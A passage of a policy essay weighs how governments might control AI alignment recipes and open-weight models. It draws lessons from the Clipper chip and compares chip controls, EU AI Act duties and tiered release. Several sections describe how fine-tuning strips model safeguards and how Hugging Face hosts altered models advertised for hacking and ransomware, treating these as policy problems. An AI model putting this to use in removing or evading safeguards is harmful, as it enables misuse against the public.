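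Congress has given Commerce a reasonable test for such cases. Before controlling an emerging technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department must consider how far foreigners have developed it, how a control would affect American development, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean applies this test to AI and concludes that many controls on software would be ineffective. The case for controlling a published recipe is weaker than for most software, because Chinese and European groups already have comparable methods, a control would burden the same American universities and non-profits as compulsory review would, and anyone can copy a paper. The case is stronger for an unpublished method that only one or two American companies have.

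Defining what a rule covers would also be difficult. In 2013 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* recounts that the definition also covered the tools that security testers use to protect their clients, and that the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed version of the rule after the testers objected. A rule on alignment methods would have the same problem, because the same data can train a model to refuse or to comply.

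If the government let developers publish only their older safety methods, it could also repeat the mistake of export-grade encryption, which was weakened for use abroad but became a danger to Americans too. Foreign developers without good methods of their own would train models with weaker safeguards, and Americans would use those models, as many already use Chinese ones.

### Recipes first published in China or Europe

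An American export licence has almost no effect on a recipe developed abroad, because the knowledge is coming into the country. Ai2's reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 builds on GRPO, a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model. American officials had no say in either release. A licence requirement could only have stopped Ai2 from sharing its improvements to GRPO abroad.

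The US government has considered restricting the use of foreign AI models. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials suggested in 2026 that they were about to impose controls on Chinese open models, in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. According to Lawfare, the Treasury Secretary said that sanctions were under consideration. Such measures could deter American companies from hosting or buying a particular Chinese model, but they are poorly suited to restricting a research paper. The Harvard essay notes that the main law on sanctions forbids the President to control "informational materials". It is arguable whether that phrase covers model weights, but it clearly covers a research paper.

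Governments could try to restrict these recipes together, as they did with encryption through the Wassenaar Arrangement. That would require the cooperation of China, which is not a member, and the European Union, whose export rules also exempt information in the public domain. Countries joined the encryption agreement partly because each had an intelligence service that wanted to read other people's messages. They have less reason to suppress a method for making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, since most would like their own companies to use it.

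## Key escrow, hosting rules and chip controls

Anyone can copy a published recipe, but only a few companies can make an advanced chip or run a website that serves millions of models. Governments can therefore try to control products, services and hardware instead of publications. Such a rule works best at a chokepoint, a place in a supply chain with so few holders that officials can enforce the rule there. Five tests help to predict whether a particular rule will work:

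1. **Few holders.** Only a small number of people or companies have the thing the rule controls, so officials know whom to inspect.
2. **Visible breaches.** Somebody can tell when a person or company breaks the rule.
3. **No ready foreign substitute.** People can't get much the same thing from a country where the rule doesn't apply.
4. **A reversible breach.** After a breach, somebody can undo most of its effect, for example by closing an account.
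5. **A tolerable cost to lawful users.** The rule doesn't take away too much from people who were doing nothing wrong.

A rule can do well on several of these and still achieve little. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order applied to one company, took effect within hours and was easy to lift. But other models could do the same work, and every lawful customer lost access.

### How the Clipper chip was meant to work

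In 1992 AT&T announced a box that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it, partly by promising to buy a large number of the devices. According to a government briefing published by the privacy group EPIC (1993), the plan was for 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each. The White House announced the new system, the Clipper chip, in April 1993, and AT&T recalled the DES version.

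Officials thought they had three choices, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). They could let strong encryption spread, promote weak encryption, or promote strong encryption to which the government held spare keys. They chose the spare keys, an arrangement called key escrow. It worked like this:

1. The factory gave each chip a permanent secret number, its unit key. The government split this key into two halves and stored one at the Commerce Department and the other at the Treasury.
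2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key and used it to encrypt the conversation.
3. Each chip also sent an access field of 128 bits. This held the session key, locked with the chip's unit key, along with the chip's serial number and a short check value. A further key, common to all Clipper chips, locked the whole field.
4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had accepted an access field.
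5. Police with a court order could record the call, open the field and read the serial number. The two departments would then hand over their halves of that chip's unit key, which unlocked the session key and so the call.

If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the two halves, the unit key is

$$K_U = K_1 \oplus K_2$$

where $\oplus$ compares them bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. A thief who stole one half would learn nothing about the key, so a corrupt official in one department could not listen in alone.

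Skipjack gave an ordinary eavesdropper $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, times as many possible keys to try as DES did. But the cipher was secret, and people could get it only inside tamper-resistant chips. *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994) explains that a version of Skipjack without the access field would have defeated the purpose of escrow. The government therefore departed from Kerckhoffs's principle deliberately, hiding the design partly to protect its own access.

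### The flaw that Blaze found

Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, asked what stopped somebody from using the cipher without sending a working access field, while most critics were asking whether people should trust the government with their keys. The NSA lent him a card containing a related chip intended for computers and agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

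Very little stopped Clipper users from evading key escrow. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't verify that the access field would lead the police to the session key. It relied on a 16-bit check value, which had only 65,536 possibilities, compared with about $10^{24}$ for the 80-bit session key. Blaze showed in 1994 that a user could exploit this to communicate with ordinary Clipper devices at the full strength of Skipjack while leaving the police with nothing usable.

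Someone passed a draft of the paper to *The New York Times*, which put the story on its front page. Some AT&T executives couldn't see why an employee should publish flaws in a system the company was selling, but the managers of Bell Laboratories defended him.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that the bypass took "substantial time and trouble". This was true for telephones, since Blaze himself estimated that the method could delay a call by 28 minutes. Landau and colleagues also thought the bypass would work for email but probably not for the secure telephones of the day. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid police surveillance would choose something simpler, such as using a device without escrow or encrypting the message a second time. This was a reasonable defence of the chip, but in making it NIST conceded a much bigger problem with the policy, which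 was that the people the government most wanted to listen to could easily avoid Clipper altogether.

### Why hardly anyone bought it

Clipper was voluntary. Even federal agencies could choose another approved cipher, and private buyers could choose anything. AT&T was the only company that made a complete product with it.

The National Research Council reported that AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its telephone devices by early 1996, including models without the Clipper chip. If the government bought the 9,000 it had planned to, everyone else bought at most about 6,000. According to the photo caption *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the only major customer, and most of its devices sat unopened in storage for over ten years. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* describes the project as defunct by 1996.

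Blaze doubts that a sounder design would have saved the Clipper chip. A growing database of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target for thieves and spies. The chip cost about $15 in batches of 10,000, and the industry expected it to add about $60 to the price of a finished product, while software could do the encryption for almost nothing. Foreign buyers had little reason to want a telephone when the US government held a key to it, and by March 1994 the software industry had already counted 152 foreign products that used DES.

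Officials tried other versions of escrow for a few more years, then gave up when they loosened the export rules. The disaster police had predicted was slow to arrive. Blaze reports that in 2010, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never kept them from the evidence. They found other ways to get it, often through the suspect's own computer. Those figures predate the spread of messaging apps that encrypt everything by default, so they are weak evidence about how encryption affects police work now.

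### Safeguards that the owner cannot remove

If a government required every open-weight model to contain safeguards that users couldn't remove, it would, as with Clipper, be asking people to own a product with a part that sometimes works against them. The requirement would be harder to enforce than Clipper because the escrow ran inside a tamper-resistant chip, whereas a model's weights are numbers in a file that the owner can edit. A caller who bypassed the escrow also still needed the chip at the other end of the line to accept the call, but a model running at home doesn't have to pass any such check. And each person who evaded Clipper needed equipment capable of doing so, while one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone.

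No developer could comply with such a rule at present, because enough fine-tuning can undo any known safeguard. The rule would therefore effectively ban open weights for whatever models it covered. Banning the release of some very dangerous models may be justified, but a government that wants to do that should say so and explain why the ban is worth its drawbacks, instead of requiring a technology that doesn't exist.

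It would be more realistic to require steps that developers can take and inspectors can check. A rule could require a developer to fine-tune its own model to be harmful before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and report how harmful the model became. It might also require the developer to show that it had considered filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

### What Hugging Face removes

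Most people who want an altered model download one, usually from Hugging Face, rather than make it themselves, so the site looks like a chokepoint. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the AI publication Transformer, examined how the site polices its collection. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. That is only about 0.3% of the two million models it hosted a year earlier, but it gives anyone looking for one plenty of choice.

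Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that answers everything may not have been designed for any of those purposes, so the policy doesn't clearly forbid it. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, and that other uploaders still advertised models for attacks. One of these models came with claims that testers had used it to produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

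The episode suggests that the company acted at least partly on a label, which is a weak way to enforce a policy because an uploader can rename the model. The count of 6,500 also depends on labels, so it misses altered models without a tag, and it includes many that are probably too weak to help a criminal. A better rule would be based on a model's abilities as well as its refusals, and would focus on the few altered models that can do serious damage. GLM-5.3 may be one of them. Anthropic found that it could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that with its safeguards removed it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

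Restrictions would burden lawful users. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same investigation, reports his claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who is worried about models without safeguards, accepts that they are useful for investigating flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks.

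Violations of hosting rules are relatively easy to spot, because anyone can search the site and complain. But people can also share files directly with each other or use another host, such as ModelScope, Alibaba's large model-hosting site in China. Deleting a page also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### Pushing people to places nobody watches

NIST's remark about simpler alternatives is an early version of a common objection to such restrictions. If Hugging Face deletes altered models, people will get them from sites with no policy. If American companies tighten access to closed models, customers will move to open ones that nobody monitors. The restriction then does no good and may make misuse harder to see.

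Woodward gives the usual reply that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from offering the finished model to everybody. Some people will give up if they have to do the work themselves. American officials made the same argument about encryption in the 1990s. According to Landau and colleagues, the officials believed that free programs on the internet hardly affected intelligence gathering, because a foreign organisation with secrets to protect would rather buy a product from a company it trusted. The test in which only a third of people managed to send a message correctly with PGP suggests the officials had a point.

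Simple arithmetic shows when each side is right. Let $g$ be the share of would-be misusers who give up when a model becomes harder to get. The rest go somewhere with less supervision, where each of them does $m$ times as much harm as before. The restriction reduces total harm if

$$(1-g)\,m < 1$$

If moving makes each person who continues twice as harmful, more than half of the original group have to give up for total harm to fall. If it makes them only 10% more harmful, about one in eleven is enough.

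For hosting rules, $m$ should be close to 1, so even modest friction helps. Hugging Face can't see what people do with a model on their own computers, so little supervision is lost when someone downloads it elsewhere. For a closed service, $m$ could be much larger, because anyone who leaves escapes the company's monitoring. The objection is therefore strong against driving customers away from monitored services, as the June 2026 order briefly did, but weak against deleting altered models from a website.

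Friction also depends on the size of the model. Downloading Kimi K3's 5.6 terabytes of weights over a home connection at 100 megabits a second would take more than five days, while a small altered model takes minutes. But $g$ is probably lowest among the people who could do the most damage. Taking down a model might put off a bored teenager or a lazy fraudster, but a state-backed group will make its own.

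### Chips and rented computing power

Advanced AI chips come closer to being a chokepoint than any recipe does. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. They are also physical objects that someone has to ship, power and cool. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022.

Even here, enforcement depends on everyone knowing the rule. In November 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Its decision in May 2025 to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule left people unsure whether the extended requirement still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that officials did not confirm that it did until May 31, 2026. By then, according to Quartz (2026), there were questions about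 whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to acquire Nvidia's most advanced chips without licences.

A Chinese company can also leave the chips in Malaysia and rent them over the internet. A January 2026 BIS rule made some applicants for chip licences list the Chinese customers who would use the chips remotely. In November BIS went much further, with a rule it describes as closing a way round the existing limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days from November 19 to get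 a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chips. Because of worries about smuggling, the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American-owned buyers.

"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. To find a chip's score, one multiplies the trillions of operations it can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training models, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equal to roughly 760 of them. Assuming H100s throughout, some of the training already described would compare with it as follows:

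| Work | Chips | Combined score | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Olmo 3 32B | 1,024 | 16.2 million | 135% |
| Extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 | 224 | 3.5 million | 30% |
| One of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks | 2 | 32,000 | 0.3% |

The rule could therefore hinder a Chinese company that wants to train a large model from scratch, but it would hardly affect one that wants to apply a published recipe to a model it already has, and it is irrelevant to someone removing safeguards. The threshold also applies to computing speed rather than total computation, so a company that rented 700 H100s for a year would stay below it and could still do more than four times the computation Olmo 3 needed.

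Chip controls may still reduce the misuse of open models indirectly. If Chinese developers can't train such capable models, the open models that people strip of safeguards a year or two later will be less capable. This benefit depends on the controls working, takes time, and doesn't extend to models people have already downloaded. China also makes its own chips, but they are evidently not a full substitute yet, since Chinese companies go to so much trouble to rent American ones.

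A data centre operator can cut off a customer in minutes, which is much easier than recovering a shipped chip. But the customer keeps any weights it has already trained.

The November rule tightened the government's control over computing power, but it also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights, which had been the government's only general control on AI models.

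### What European law asks of open developers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes another approach by regulating companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including foreign companies and those that give their models away. Most developers must keep technical documentation, explain their models to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must cover training methods and the main design choices, so it describes much of the recipe. Developers must show it to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it.

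A developer that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, is exempt from the first two of these duties. This is rather odd, because publishing the weights, which are easier to misuse than the recipe, frees the developer from having to document its training. The developer can also keep the recipe secret from the public and normally from the AI Office. The exemption would help outside researchers more if it also required publishing the recipe.

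The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose what the act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, about twice the generous estimate for Olmo 3. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not the weights are open. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model, which would end official distribution but would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

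The duties stay mainly with the original developer. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount, and even Olmo 3's complete post-training would probably fall below the threshold. European law can therefore require a large developer to test what happens when people tamper with its model, but it places few duties on the people who tamper with it.

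### Release in tiers

Tiered release gives different people different amounts of access. Toh and Jain would vary access by model size, while Z.AI varied it over time by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside models, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about altered models. According to 何, Arditi wants something between models that only their developers control and models with almost no limits.

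For a recipe, the tiers could follow its parts, with the principles and test results open to everyone and the full training data reserved for vetted researchers. The vetting has to involve more than asking users to accept conditions. One of the altered GLM-5.3 models on Hugging Face had only that requirement, so anyone willing to click a button could download it.

A tier with copies in it is also only as secret as its least careful member. If each of $n$ recipients has an independent chance $p$ of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

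$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five recipients and nearly 40% with fifty. A developer that wants many outsiders to study something dangerous should therefore let them use it on the developer's computers instead of sending them the files. If a leak would do only moderate harm, sending copies is simpler, and a delay of a year or two may be enough protection.

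### The regimes compared

The scores below are judgements, and some of the rules have never been put into practice. "Yes" means a regime passes the test. Adding up the passes would be misleading, because one bad failure can defeat a rule. Irreversibility is the most common problem.

| Regime | Few holders | Visible breaches | No ready foreign substitute | Reversible breach | Tolerable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
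| Voluntary review of cryptography papers, 1981 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Export licences for encryption | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Clipper chip | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Export licences for closed weights, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Order against Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| NSA rules reported in December 2026 | Yes | Partly | Partly, for some months | No | Partly |
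| Compulsory review or licensing of alignment recipes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unremovable safeguards in open-weight models | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hosting rules for altered models | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, if narrow |
| Limits on chip shipments | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Limits on remote computing power | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| EU duties on developers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
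| Tiered release | Yes, at first | Partly | Partly | No, once files leak | Yes |
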